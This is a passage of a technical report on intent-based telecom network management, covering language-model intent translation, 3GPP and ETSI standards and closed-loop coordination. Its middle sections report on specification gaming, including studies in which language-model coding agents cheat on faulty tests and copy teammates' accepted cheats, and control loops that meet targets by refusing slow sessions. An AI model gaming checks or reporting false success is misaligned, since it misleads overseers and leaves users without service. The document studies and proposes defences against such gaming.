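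Customers cannot easily resolve conflicts among themselves either. When the system lists possible outcomes, it "shall not" report how one customer's request would affect another's, because customers are not supposed to know about each other's intents (clause 5.3.9.2). This protects confidentiality, but the hospital would not learn from that report that its request would slow down a nearby ambulance station, so only the operator is in a position to weigh the two.

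ETSI's zero-touch group studied priorities and utility goals in an earlier report, GR ZSM 011, and its specification GS ZSM 016 covers closed loops controlled by intents. But in clause 4.3 of its informative 2026 study, GR ZSM 021, ETSI acknowledged that "managing multi-intent conflicts remains an ongoing challenge".

Checking intents in pairs does not find every conflict. If a cell has 100 units of capacity and three intents need 40 each, any two fit, but all three together need 120. The number of combinations also grows quickly with group size. A hundred intents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

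### When a language model translates the operator's words

Operators have so far stated their goals by filling in fields. With a language model, an operator can write a sentence instead, which the model then has to interpret. "Reliable", for example, could refer to lost packets, dropped connections or hours without an outage. Because the operator no longer chooses the measure directly, the model can introduce a mistake before the network's own checks begin.

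Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026), in *From Intents to Actions*, describe a system of this kind developed at Ericsson and tested in a simulated 5G network. It has three agents:

- The **interpreter** uses a small language model to turn the operator's sentence into a template with one objective and a list of constraints. "Minimum user rate above 7Mbps" becomes throughput, minimum, per user, at least 7 Mbps.
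- The **optimizer** searches for the balance between competing aims that best satisfies the template. It updates this balance once a second.
- The **controller** decides how much data to pack into each radio transmission. Packing in more data raises speed but causes more errors. The controller learned this trade-off through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and it makes decisions in less than a millisecond.

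The language model works only at the slowest level, so a delay in its answer does not hold up transmissions.

For the translation, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model small enough for the limited computing power of existing radio equipment. They generated 30,000 templates and paired each with three wordings, ranging from formal 3GPP language to casual requests.

| Model | Valid format | Correct objective | Correct constraints | All correct |
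|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 45% | 21.5% | 11.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

Before fine-tuning, every template had a valid format but almost nine in ten were wrong, so a format check would have caught none of the errors. After fine-tuning, one intent in 50 would still go to the optimizer with a mistake. These mistakes were all in the constraints, which contain the operator's limits. The rate could be higher for real operators, whose requests may be vaguer than generated ones. A larger model might do better but would need more computing power.

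In one simulation, the intent was to maximize throughput while "guaranteeing 99.99% reliability" for one type of traffic. The system was more reliable than the standard method and an earlier reinforcement-learning controller. It exceeded 99.99% during 94% of a two-minute run but lost a few packets when the radio signal faded badly, so the "guarantee" was in practice a target that the system could miss.

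In another intent, the operator asked for maximum throughput in the cell and at least 7 Mbps on average for streaming users "whenever possible". For this intent, when the network misses a target too often, a second language model recommends raising the target, lowering it or leaving it alone, and gives a reason. Ordinary code then sets the size of any change. It keeps the target between a floor and a ceiling, limits the size and number of changes, and enforces a waiting period between them.

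In a worked example, the data rate was below 7 Mbps in 60% of the measurements and averaged 6.92 Mbps. The model recommended a lower target, and the code set it to 6.92 Mbps, the average the network was already achieving. In the simulation, throughput for the whole cell rose 4.79% after the adjustments began. The gain came from moving radio capacity away from users with poor signals, who would have struggled to reach 7 Mbps.

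That is a sensible reading of "whenever possible", but it would be dangerous to interpret the hospital's intent that way. The template in the worked example marks the data-rate constraint as adjustable and leaves the limits on errors and latency fixed, a distinction that 3GPP's targets lack. But a language model writes the template, so it could mistranslate the intent and mark the hospital's latency limit as adjustable.

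Demirel and colleagues list four ways in which the interpreter can fail:

| Failure | What happens | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt sensitivity | The model produces malformed or ambiguous output | Strict formats, banned tokens and regression tests |
| Distribution shift | Traffic or radio conditions differ from those in training | Normalised data, hints about error rates and, in extreme cases, a return to fixed rules |
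| Over-actuation | Too many changes to a target make the network unstable | Caps, waiting periods and a limited number of changes |
| Explainability drift | The model's stated reasons no longer match the measurements | Reasons that must cite the numbers, with logs for checking |

None of these remedies reliably catches a well-formed template with the wrong content. The system checks that each threshold lies in a plausible range and that its direction makes sense. These checks would reject a demand for latency of at least 20 ms, but they could accept a maximum of 50 ms when the operator had asked for 20 ms.

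Clemm and colleagues recommend that the system show the user its refined version of an intent for validation and ask about anything unclear. The operator could then correct its own mistakes as well as the model's. For example, an engineer who saw "average latency below 20 ms" might realise that nine packets at 9 ms and one at 110 ms would satisfy it.

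## When a network meets its targets but not their purpose

A system can translate an intent correctly and still meet the target in a way the operator never wanted. This is called specification gaming, and software can do it without malice or any understanding of the target. A control loop that keeps whatever raises its score will find such a shortcut if its controls allow one.

### Refusing the slow sessions

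In this constructed example, users request 1,000 data sessions from a cell in an hour, and 900 of them stay below a latency limit. The operator's target is 95%, so the cell is 50 sessions short. The control loop can adjust the minimum signal strength at which the cell accepts a session. Phones with weak signals tend to have slow sessions, partly because the cell has to resend more of their data.

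The loop raises the threshold slightly and the percentage improves, so it raises the threshold again. Eventually the cell refuses 60 of the 100 slow sessions, and the report covers only the remaining 940:

900 ÷ 940 = 95.7%

The loop has met its target, but the remaining sessions are no faster than before and 60 users have no service at all.

The measure gives almost as much credit for turning a user away as for helping one. If *N* is the number of sessions, *g* the number of fast ones and *t* the target, the two ways to reach the target are:

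- speed up *tN* − *g* sessions, which is 50 here
- refuse (*tN* − *g*) ÷ *t* slow sessions, which is 53 here after rounding up

A network can refuse 53 sessions by changing one parameter, but speeding up 50 might require new equipment. Bista (2026) warns in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of gaming can look like improvement, for instance when a controller reduces packet loss by rejecting difficult traffic.

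Operators can also have good reasons to refuse traffic. Lisboa, Bruno and Both (2026), in *TriSLA*, built a system that predicts whether a network can support a requested slice, a virtual network with its own performance guarantees, before deciding whether to accept it. On emulated radio, transport and core networks, every slice the system accepted met its service agreement, compared with 51.2% under a method that reacted to problems after deployment.

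However, the system accepted only 128 of 240 requests, so 53% of requests led to a compliant slice. If the reactive method accepted all 240, its 51.2% amounts to about 123 compliant slices. Nearly all of the difference between 51% and 100% would then come from leaving refused requests out of the calculation. The researchers designed the system to refuse infeasible requests, and an early refusal lets a customer ask for something more modest, so this isn't gaming. But an operator who saw only the 51% and 100% figures would greatly overestimate how many more customers the new system serves.

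### Closing one route at a time

An operator who notices the refusals could add a second target, such as refusing no more than 2% of sessions. The loop could then refuse only 20, which raises the score to 900 ÷ 980, or 91.8%. It would need another way to reach 95%, and several remain:

| Added rule | What it prevents | What the loop could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse no more than 2% of sessions | Refusing 60 slow sessions | Accept slow sessions, then cut them off before they count |
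| Cut off no more than 1% of sessions | Cutting off most of the slow sessions | Move slow sessions to a neighbouring cell that has no target |
| Count every request, including refused ones | Any gain from refusals | Shrink the cell's coverage so that distant phones never send a request |
| Keep coverage at its present size | Losing distant phones | Split fast users' traffic into more sessions |
| Count users instead of sessions | Padding the total with fast sessions | Take capacity from the 50 slowest users to bring the other 50 under the limit |

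If shrinking the coverage removes 60 slow sessions, the score is again 95.7%. Splitting traffic takes more effort, because the loop would have to create 1,000 extra fast sessions to reach 95% (1,900 out of 2,000). Taking capacity from the slowest users brings 950 users under the limit, which helps some of them, but the other 50 could wait several seconds for each page. Bista advises looking at separate classes of traffic and at the worst results as well as the average, which would reveal those 50 but would still miss any group that nobody thought to define as a class.

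Another approach combines the aims in one reward. *SliceWise* (2026) describes a learning controller for the radio network whose reward grows with the number of users it admits. The formula multiplies this number by a score between 0 and 1 for each admitted user, so refusing everyone earns nothing. A user's score is higher when their average delay is further below the limit.

But the formula can still favour refusing a user with a poor connection. Suppose the controller has admitted *k* users and one more would not slow down the others. Admitting the newcomer multiplies the reward by (*k* + 1) ÷ *k* and by the newcomer's delay score, so it raises the reward only if that score is above *k* ÷ (*k* + 1). With nine users already admitted, the newcomer needs a score above 0.9, and with 99, above 0.99. The fuller the cell, the more the formula favours turning away people with poor connections,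 even if they would do no harm to anyone else.

Experimental evidence suggests that gaming shifts to whichever loopholes remain open. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), researchers trained a language model on a reward with three known kinds of loophole. When they closed two, the model concentrated on the third. Training on the true objective for 80 steps suppressed the gaming, but when the flawed reward returned, the model resumed sustained gaming within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The experiment used a language model rather than a network controller, but it suggests that an operator who fixes a target should keep checking for the old behaviour, particularly after restoring an earlier configuration.

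### What the standards require

ETSI's study GR ZSM 021 comes close to describing this problem in its example of a cleaning robot (clause 4.4.3). Each way of instructing the robot has a loophole, although the study does not state them. A robot told to follow a sweeping route can miss a spill beside it, one told to remove dust and hair can leave mud, and one told to make the floor look clean can push the dirt under a rug. An intent, like the last of these instructions, describes how things should look at the end, so the danger is that a network hides a problem instead of fixing it, for example when refused sessions no longer appear in the figures.

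The study's example of a video that stutters while every KPI looks normal (clause 4.3) adds the useful principle that a customer's experience can override the KPIs. However, ETSI's two-loop design also has a "self-awareness" module that compares the network's state with the desired one to determine whether the system has fulfilled an intent (clause 6.3.1). The agent would therefore assess its own work, and could count a stuttering video as a success if nobody reported it.

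ETSI proposes that standards bodies work on deriving objectives from intents and on setting weights, priorities and "mutual constraints" between those objectives. A mutual constraint could tie the latency target to the number of refusals. ETSI also wants systems to get better at handling bad conditions that their own decisions cause. But the study is not binding, and clauses 4 to 8 of version 1.1.1 do not recommend measuring outcomes independently, auditing for gaming or using metrics that the system does not optimise. The nearest recommendations, in clause 7, are to monitor agents for unusual decisions and to make decisions traceable.

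3GPP's intent specification, TS 28.312, binds suppliers that claim conformance. According to clause 4.1.1 of ETSI's edition, V19.5.0, an intent "needs to be quantifiable from network data". This makes results checkable, but it excludes anything the network cannot measure, such as video that stutters while every KPI is normal. When a network operator issues the intent, 3GPP assigns both the work and its evaluation to the equipment supplier (clauses 4.1.2 and 4.2.2), so the supplier's software evaluates its own work.

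Clauses 4 to 5.3.5 of that version do not require independent measurement of the outcome, audits for gaming or the use of measures outside the system's targets. Operators can protect themselves to some extent by setting a target for the share of users with low speeds (clause 5.1.5) or by combining an energy-saving target with targets for speed and latency (clause 5.1.7). They can also request the achieved values, but these come from the system under evaluation, so they are not an independent check.

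Huawei's *Rel-20 pCR on TR 28.881 Solution, evaluation and conclusion* (2026), a proposal to 3GPP, points out that a system can report an intent as fulfilled because a few extreme values have raised the average. For example, if nine users get 2 Mbps and one beside the mast gets 50 Mbps, the average is 6.8 Mbps. This meets a target of 5 Mbps on average, although nine of the ten users are below it. To make the reports more informative, Huawei proposes adding statistics such as the distribution of results or the share of cases that meet the target.

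The proposal is part of a 3GPP study, not a binding specification, and the draft requirement is only a "should". The working group submitted the study for approval in March 2026, and the study's summary, 3GPP's *Study on intent driven management service for mobile network phase 4* (2026), lists reporting among the planned enhancements. A distribution of speeds would reveal the nine slow users but not the 60 refused sessions, because a phone that never connects has no speed to measure.

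The action logs that ETSI's closed-loop specification requires could help an auditor find such cases. In the refused-sessions example, though, the loop raised a signal threshold. An auditor would have to compare that log entry with the number of refusals before and after it to discover how the score improved.

### Agents that copy one another's cheating

*A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) applies Goodhart's law to KPIs: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It proposes using agents built on language models, which could reason about the operator's goals instead of optimising KPIs. An agent that can read "serve everyone in the valley" has an advantage over a control loop that only receives a percentage, but it can still break a rule it understands.

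Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents that wrote software rather than running networks. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

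An agent that receives an infeasible intent is in a similar position. It can report failure, which 3GPP's model allows, or find some way to make the measured value meet the target.

Agents often worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". These results come from several experiments with the model gpt-5.6-luna:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
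|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| The record contained only honest work | 4% |
| The record contained an accepted cheat | 94% |
| The record contained an accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| The record contained a cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% did so in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents who worked alone with this sentence, 30 cheated. When Vaid removed the sentence from the instructions for team agents with an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated.

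In a network, the status "fulfilled" could have the same effect as the label "accepted". ETSI's proposed architecture includes long-term memory that several agents can share (clause 6.3.1 of GR ZSM 021). If one agent met its latency target by refusing sessions, other agents could find that method in the shared memory, apparently approved by its "fulfilled" status. Nobody has shown this in a live telecom network, but an operator could test for it by adding such an entry to the memory in a simulation.

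Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code. One planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they gave warnings, it reached only 12%. Warnings did much less once a cheat had been labelled as accepted. Despite a warning, 82% of agents cheated, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label. An operator should therefore look for gaming before marking an intent as fulfilled, since a later correction may not stop other agents from copying it.

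Some results are more reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks of 256 agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. Operators might therefore reduce the spread of cheating by choosing models carefully and restarting agents between tasks.

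The high rates also depend on the set-up. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and no agent could pass the faulty test honestly. Agents would probably cheat less where they could succeed honestly. Network targets range from easy to impossible, so the experiments are most relevant to intents that the network cannot fulfil.

### Keeping costs apart from the reward

If a controller's reward covers only one aim, nothing in the reward limits the damage it does to other aims. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) demonstrated this in a simulated company network. This setting is closer to telecom operations than a programming test is, but it is not a telecom network. Five agents defended the network against an intruder. They could restore a compromised machine, which removed the intruder but took the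 machine offline for a while.

Silva set a budget of 50 restorations per episode. Every method trained on the security reward alone exceeded it in every episode, with averages between 311 and 430. The agents had found a sensible way to earn reward in the simulator, but at a real company it would have constantly taken machines offline.

Silva's alternative keeps operational costs separate from the reward and gives each cost its own budget. Besides downtime, there are budgets for responses without evidence of an attack and for changes to the firewall. In simplified form, with one cost, the controller learns to maximise:

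*R* − *λ*(*C* − *B*)

Here *R* is the reward, *C* the cost, *B* the budget and *λ* the penalty for each unit of cost. Training raises *λ* while the cost exceeds the budget and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost falls below the budget. If the penalty were fixed, a large enough reward could outweigh any amount of harm, as when the weighted sum favoured saving energy over the hospital's latency. Under a budget, the penalty keeps rising until the controller changes its behaviour.

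| System | Episodes over the downtime budget | Average restorations |
|---|---|---|
| Security reward only | 100% | 355.4 |
| With separate costs | 0.3% | 15.5 |
| Fuller design with extra risk estimates | 13.8% | 48.2 |

These figures come from 600 episodes for each system. The fuller design also estimates rare but severe outcomes and tracks the intruder's likely state, but it exceeded the budget more often. Its average was just under 50, so ordinary variation could push an episode over the limit. An operator who cannot tolerate breaches should set the training budget below the real limit.

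Silva presents the method as a practical way to enforce budgets, not a proof that the controller will always respect them. A controller can also game the budget, because each restoration counts once, whether it interrupts a printer or a server that handles emergency calls. Nor does a low count show that the agents are doing their job, since an agent that never restores anything records no downtime. Silva therefore counts an episode as acceptable only if the agents contain the intrusion and stay within every budget.

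In the refused-sessions example, a budget of 20 refusals would limit gaming but not prevent it. The loop could refuse 20 slow sessions and speed up 31 others, giving 931 fast sessions out of 980, or 95%. Without refusals, it would have to speed up 50.

*SafeSlice* (2025) applies a related idea to slices in O-RAN networks. Its reward discourages a controller from approaching a slice's latency limit over time, while a separate layer corrects individual actions that would break the limit. If the model that predicts latency is accurate, this prevents the controller from meeting the limit on average while breaking it at particular moments.

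### Measures outside the system's control

Vaid recommends that systems accept an agent's work only after it passes hidden tests. An operator could do something similar with test phones that the control loop cannot distinguish from customers' phones. Suppose the operator starts 200 sessions at random times and places, counts refusals as failures and finds that 180 succeed within the latency limit. The estimated success rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 86% to 94%. A few hundred tests would be enough to show that the reported 95.7% does not describe what users experience.

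The system should also be unable to alter the measurement itself. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that securing the environment in which language-model agents used software tools cut the share of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Strengthening the boundary around the evaluation was the most effective single step. A similar boundary would deny a network agent permission to edit KPI definitions, reset counters or choose the observation period. It would not prevent the refused-sessions trick, which changes who gets counted without altering the counters.

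Customer complaints are another outside signal and can reveal problems that no KPI covers, but they are slow and incomplete. If one affected user in 50 complained, 60 refused sessions would lead to about one complaint, and a person whose phone will not connect may have trouble complaining. Businesses with support contracts will probably report faults more often than people with prepaid phones, so an agent that uses complaints to prioritise repairs could favour the customers who are already best served.

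Complaints can be wrong as well. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) tests troubleshooting agents with unreliable reports from users, who may blame the wrong device or describe a fault that does not exist. It criticises earlier evaluations for using only real faults with accurate reports, even though false alarms are a major cost for operators. A complaint should therefore lead to an investigation before any repair. Operators should also avoid giving an agent a target for reducing complaints, because an agent that handles customer contact could meet it by making complaints harder to file.

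### How far bounds and contracts limit the harm

Gaming can do only as much damage as the system's controls allow. A loop that can only tilt an antenna between two and eight degrees cannot rewrite its own tests, as a coding agent might. Limits on the controls also let an operator calculate how far gaming could distort a reported figure. If a share *g* of sessions is actually fast and the loop can refuse at most a share *r*, refusals cannot raise the reported share of fast sessions above *g* ÷ (1 − *r*). With 90% fast sessions and a 2% limit on refusals, the maximum is 91.8%. If the loop reports 95%, either some of the improvement is real or the figure was distorted in some other way.

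Service contracts can also give the operator a financial reason to look beyond the KPIs. A hospital that loses its connections will notice, regardless of what the operator's figures show, and may be able to claim compensation. However, the contract needs a measure that includes failures to connect. If it covers only accepted sessions, as the satisfaction rate of Lisboa and colleagues covers only accepted slices, the hospital could be refused service without any breach. People with ordinary phone plans rarely have a guarantee for a particular place, and a loop can most easily meet its targets while giving poor service to those at the edge of a cell.

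Limits on individual controls can also fail when the controls are used together. Suppose a loop may refuse 2% of sessions, cut off 1% and move 3% to a neighbouring cell. Out of 1,000 sessions, it can refuse 20 slow ones, cut off 10 and move 30. This stays within all three limits but removes 60 slow sessions from the count, and the cell again reports 95.7%. To prevent this, the operator would need to limit the total number of sessions that leave the count for any reason.

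## How closed control loops are bounded and kept from conflicting

A limit on one control loop does not stop other loops from changing the same cells, so an operator has to both bound each loop and coordinate them. 3GPP covers both tasks in its closed-loop specification, TS 28.567, which ETSI published as V19.0.0 in October 2025. The specification binds suppliers that claim conformance, but most of its requirements use "should".

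Two older 3GPP specifications, TS 28.535 and TS 28.536, cover only loops that keep a service at its promised quality. 3GPP still updates TS 28.536, and ETSI published a recent edition as *Management services for communication service assurance* (2025). TS 28.567 also covers loops for other purposes, such as repairing faults and saving energy.

ETSI's zero-touch group also covers closed control loops in its ZSM 009 series. Part 1, GS ZSM 009-1, separates the governance of a loop, including its goals and life cycle, from the coordination of several loops. Part 2 applies these ideas to use cases, and part 3 is an informative report on advanced topics.

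### From creation to deletion

In TS 28.567, a "consumer" of the management service creates and manages a loop. The consumer can be software, including another loop, or an engineer using a management tool. It can choose the components for each stage, or ask for a type of loop, such as energy saving, and let the management system assemble one. Suppliers can also deliver ready-made loops. The consumer can set the scopes of a ready-made loop but has no access to its internal parts.

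A consumer can also set conditions in advance, such as a certain number of major alarms, and the system creates the loop when they are met. The system "may" then notify the consumer of the conditions that triggered the loop (clause 7.1), so a loop could be created without the engineer on duty being told. A new loop is locked by default, which prohibits its use. Software that coordinates loops can unlock it when it detects a suitable problem, so unlocking does not always involve a person.

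The consumer gives the loop several settings. The examples here are invented:

| Setting | What it determines | Example for an energy-saving loop |
|---|---|---|
| Desired metrics | What the loop tries to improve | Energy consumption |
| Priority | Its importance from 1 (lowest) to 10 | 3 |
| Action conditions | When the loop may act | Load below 30% |
| Behaviour (optional) | Whether it acts, only recommends actions or does nothing | Only recommends |
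| Predecessors (optional) | What should run before it | Traffic forecast |

The behaviour setting is particularly useful for safety. An operator could run a new loop in recommendation mode for a month and compare its suggestions with the engineers' decisions before letting it act. But the setting is optional (clause 6.3.1.2), so a supplier can leave it out.

A loop can also escalate a decision if its confidence is below a threshold that the consumer sets on a scale such as 0 to 10. It sends its proposed change to a recipient that has a wider view of the network and can take over, prescribe an action or give guidance. The supplier decides how the loop calculates its confidence, so an overconfident loop might never escalate. The recipients that 3GPP describes are mainly other loops, along with machine-learning models, so escalation doesn't necessarily involve a person. Clause 7.4 refers to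 fields for the recipient and the escalation condition, but the data model's list of a loop's fields in clause 6.3.1.2 contains neither.

Once the loop is running, the consumer can obtain counts of missed requirements and conflicts with other loops, and the time the loop takes to recover (clause 8). The consumer "should" also be able to receive information about the loop's actions, give feedback on them and ask the loop to reverse them. In V19.0.0, however, the loop's formal report has defined content only for fault management, such as the root cause of an alarm and whether the loop cleared it (clause 6.3.3). An energy-saving loop therefore has no defined report content, although GS ZSM 009-1 does require a log of loops' actions.

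The consumer can also modify or delete the loop. Clause 9.1 of V19.0.0 lists reports among the things a consumer can create and modify, although clause 6.3.3 makes their content read-only. In 3GPP's *Rel-19 CR TS28.567 Small corrections* (2025), Nokia proposed letting consumers read and delete reports but not create or modify them. Software with permission to manage a loop could still delete the record of that loop's performance. TS 28.567 refers to "authorized" consumers but does not specify who qualifies, so the operator has to decide which people and programs receive these permissions.

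After a loop is deleted, the system keeps a record of the requirements the loop missed, the corrective actions it took and a satisfaction score. The system "shall" be able to use such records to configure new loops (clause 5.1.3), including what they measure and control. This saves work, but if an old loop had a good record because it refused slow sessions, a new loop could inherit the settings that allowed those refusals.

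### What a loop may measure, change and affect

Each loop has four scopes, which describe its place in the network. In this example, an energy-saving loop manages one cell among several neighbours:

| Scope | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Where the loop collects data | Load and energy use in cells A to D |
| Target | What the loop's purpose covers | Energy use in cell A |
| Control | What the loop may change | Transmit power of cell A |
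| Impact | Where its actions have effects | Coverage and speed in cells A to D |

3GPP also calls the control scope the "action-space". It can cover whole network functions or single parameters, and it can grow after the operator has approved the loop. The scopes are still unsettled. Clause 4.3.4 lists more than four, and according to an editor's note in clause 6.4.1, the permitted values "will be revisited".

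Loops register their scopes with a coordination entity, which is software that detects conflicts between loops. The entity applies rules set by the operator or supplier, such as a ban on overlapping scopes. If it finds a problem, it records a "potential" conflict and notifies the loops. The conflict becomes "actual" only when a loop or the entity detects a negative outcome. The entity then calculates new scopes.

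Many overlaps are harmless, such as two loops reading the same load figures, so waiting for a negative outcome avoids needless restrictions. But customers may experience the problem before the system resolves it. An operator could prohibit the most dangerous overlaps from the start, for example when two loops can both switch off the only cells covering a hospital.

These checks compare loops with one another. Clauses 4 to 9 of ETSI's edition, V19.0.0, do not require the management system to reject an action outside a loop's own control scope. An operator who wants to enforce that scope therefore has to use access permissions or a guardrail.

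The impact scope is harder to establish, because the full extent of the loop's effects may be unknown. 3GPP gives the example of a loop that acts on cell A and is expected to affect cells A to D, but also affects cells E and F. If the loop measures only A to D, it could keep reporting success while people in E and F lose service.

### How loops conflict

TS 28.567 lists five kinds of conflict, with examples for most of them:

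| Conflict | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Loops pursue incompatible results in the same part of the network | One loop aims for low energy use and another for spare capacity |
| Scope | One loop changes what another measures | An energy loop switches off a cell while another loop is measuring how load is spread |
| Trigger time | Loops run in the wrong order or too close together | A loop optimises handovers, then an energy loop switches off a neighbouring cell |
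| Action | Loops set the same parameter to different values | One loop adds capacity to a base station and another removes it |
| Metric value | Loops change different parameters that affect the same or related measures | One loop lowers an antenna's tilt to reduce interference, which disrupts another loop's handovers |

A handover is the transfer of a phone's connection from one cell to another. These kinds of conflict can overlap, because two loops with incompatible outcomes often set the same parameter to different values.

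3GPP also separates concurrent conflicts from non-concurrent ones, based on how long an action takes to show its effect. If a power change takes five minutes to affect the measurements and a second loop acts after two, the conflict is concurrent, and neither loop can determine which change caused which effect. If the second loop acts after ten minutes, its measurements reflect the full effect of the first change, and it may undo that change. 3GPP considers actions at separate times the more likely case.

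Coordination of this kind is older than TS 28.567. TS 28.627 describes a coordination function that prevents or resolves conflicts between automatic functions in self-organising networks, whose base stations adjust some of their own settings.

### Two loops and one power setting

Suppose an energy loop and a throughput loop both control the transmit power of one cell. The energy loop has to keep the base station's consumption at or below 880 watts. The throughput loop has to keep average user speed at or above 11 Mbps. The loops take turns every ten minutes:

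| Time | Loop | What it measures | Change in transmit power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Energy | 1,000 W consumed | 40 W to 20 W |
| 10:10 | Throughput | 8 Mbps | 20 W to 40 W |
| 10:20 | Energy | 1,000 W consumed | 40 W to 20 W |
| 10:30 | Throughput | 8 Mbps | 20 W to 40 W |

This adds up to 144 changes a day. Every change achieves the goal of the loop that makes it, so each loop's log looks like a series of successes. On average, the cell consumes 920 W and delivers 10 Mbps, but users' speeds keep jumping between 8 and 12 Mbps.

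TS 28.567 lets the coordination entity give priority to the loop that is furthest from meeting its requirement (clause 6.4.1). If the entity applied this rule afresh each time, the cycle would continue. At 40 W, consumption is 14% over its limit and speed is on target, so the energy loop has priority. At 20 W, consumption is within its limit but speed is 27% below its target, so the throughput loop has priority. A fixed priority would end the cycle, but the lower-priority loop would be overridden in every conflict.

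Clause 7.9 describes a longer procedure:

1. The loops register their scopes. A loop that has already acted also registers its action and how much change it can tolerate.
2. Before acting, the next loop submits its plan. The coordination entity compares the plan with earlier actions and accepts or refuses it.
3. If the entity accepts the plan, the loop carries it out and watches whether it exceeds the other loops' tolerances.
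4. If it does, the loop reports a conflict. The loops then tell the entity how useful each possible setting is to them and how much the parameter matters.
5. The entity calculates a compromise and sends it to the loop to carry out.

At 10:10, the entity could refuse the throughput loop's plan because it reverses the energy loop's change. This would stop the cycle but leave the cell at 20 W only because the energy loop acted first. If the entity accepts the plan, the procedure can continue towards a compromise.

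3GPP suggests the Nash social welfare function as one way to calculate the compromise. It multiplies the loops' usefulness scores and selects the setting with the highest product. In this example, the scores run from 0 to 100:

| Transmit power | Consumption | Speed | Usefulness to energy loop | Usefulness to throughput loop | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 W | 840 W | 8 Mbps | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
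| 25 W | 880 W | 9 Mbps | 90 | 45 | 4,050 |
| 30 W | 920 W | 10 Mbps | 70 | 70 | **4,900** |
| 35 W | 960 W | 11 Mbps | 45 | 90 | 4,050 |
| 40 W | 1,000 W | 12 Mbps | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The entity selects 30 W. Multiplying the loops' scores protects each loop better than the weighted sums operators can use for intents, because a score of zero for either loop makes the product zero.

The entity should also consider how much the parameter matters to each loop. 3GPP does not specify how, but one way is to use the loops' levels of interest as exponents. If the throughput loop's interest is three times as high, the entity maximises:

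*u*ₑ × *u*ₜ³

*u*ₑ is the setting's usefulness to the energy loop, and *u*ₜ is its usefulness to the throughput loop. The best setting is now 35 W, which meets the speed target but not the energy target.

The loops supply these numbers themselves, and clauses 6.4.1 and 7.9.2 of V19.0.0 do not require anyone to check them. A loop rewarded for throughput could learn that overstating its interest leads to more power. This would be specification gaming through the coordination process, even if the loop never altered a KPI. The operator could prevent it by setting the levels of interest itself.

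At a compromise setting of 30 W, the cell misses both original targets, so each loop may still try to change the power. The coordination entity can keep the setting stable by narrowing the range that each loop may use. The operator may also have to relax a target, which 3GPP allows the system to recommend.

### How much the coordination entity can prevent

How much control the entity has depends on whether it or the loops send the commands. 3GPP recommends that the loops coordinate through the entity but carry out their own actions. It advises against sending every action through the entity because this would concentrate too much responsibility in one place. Under the recommended arrangement, however, a faulty loop can change the network even after the entity has refused the action.

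Some effects of an action become visible only afterward, so Clause 7.5 describes a way for affected loops to score it. The acting loop reports what it did and when the effects should appear. Each affected loop then sends a score from 0 to 10, where 0 means the action was completely unacceptable and should never be repeated in that context. The entity can combine the scores into a weighted average, which the acting loop uses to decide whether to revise or undo its action.

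But if nine loops give a score of 9 and a loop responsible for emergency calls gives 0, the average with equal weights is 8.1, which looks like strong approval. An operator could avoid this by treating a zero from certain loops as a veto. The procedure also needs more work before suppliers can implement it uniformly, since some of its data models "need to be extended", according to a note in clause 7.5.

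The coordination entity may also stop checking a loop that has consistently made good decisions about large changes, by adding it to a list of trusted loops (clause 6.4.1). This saves time, but ETSI's edition, V19.0.0, does not specify how many good decisions are enough or when a loop should lose its trusted status (clauses 5.4.2.5, 6.3.16, 6.4.1 and 7.10). Consumers can read the list but not edit it, so an operator could not remove a loop through that field. This is a problem for continual learning, because a loop could be added to the list for decisions made with one model and stay there after the model has changed.

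Suppliers also have considerable freedom over whether to provide any of this, because all the requirements for handling conflicts in clause 5.4.3 use "should". The entity can itself be another closed loop or a machine-learning model, and then somebody has to check its decisions too.

### Conflicts between xApps

The xApps in O-RAN's near-real-time controller can conflict in similar ways. The O-RAN Alliance classifies these conflicts by how easily the controller can recognise them:

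| Type | Example | Closest match in TS 28.567 | How the controller can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Two xApps request different power settings for the same cell | Action conflict | Compare the requests before carrying them out |
| Indirect | One xApp changes an antenna's tilt and another changes a handover threshold, and both shift the boundary between cells | Metric-value conflict | Check the results afterwards and correct them |
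| Implicit | One xApp protects premium users' speeds and unexpectedly slows everyone else down | Effects outside the known impact scope | Look for unexplained changes, since nobody has identified the link |

*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes O-RAN's existing mechanisms as mostly rule-based. These mechanisms may suppress one of the conflicting actions or restore an earlier configuration after performance has fallen. In the power example, a rule that favours throughput would suppress the energy loop's changes and leave the cell at 40 W. This ends the cycle at once, whereas 3GPP's procedure needs several messages to reach 30 W. Speed matters for xApps, which may have to act within ten milliseconds.

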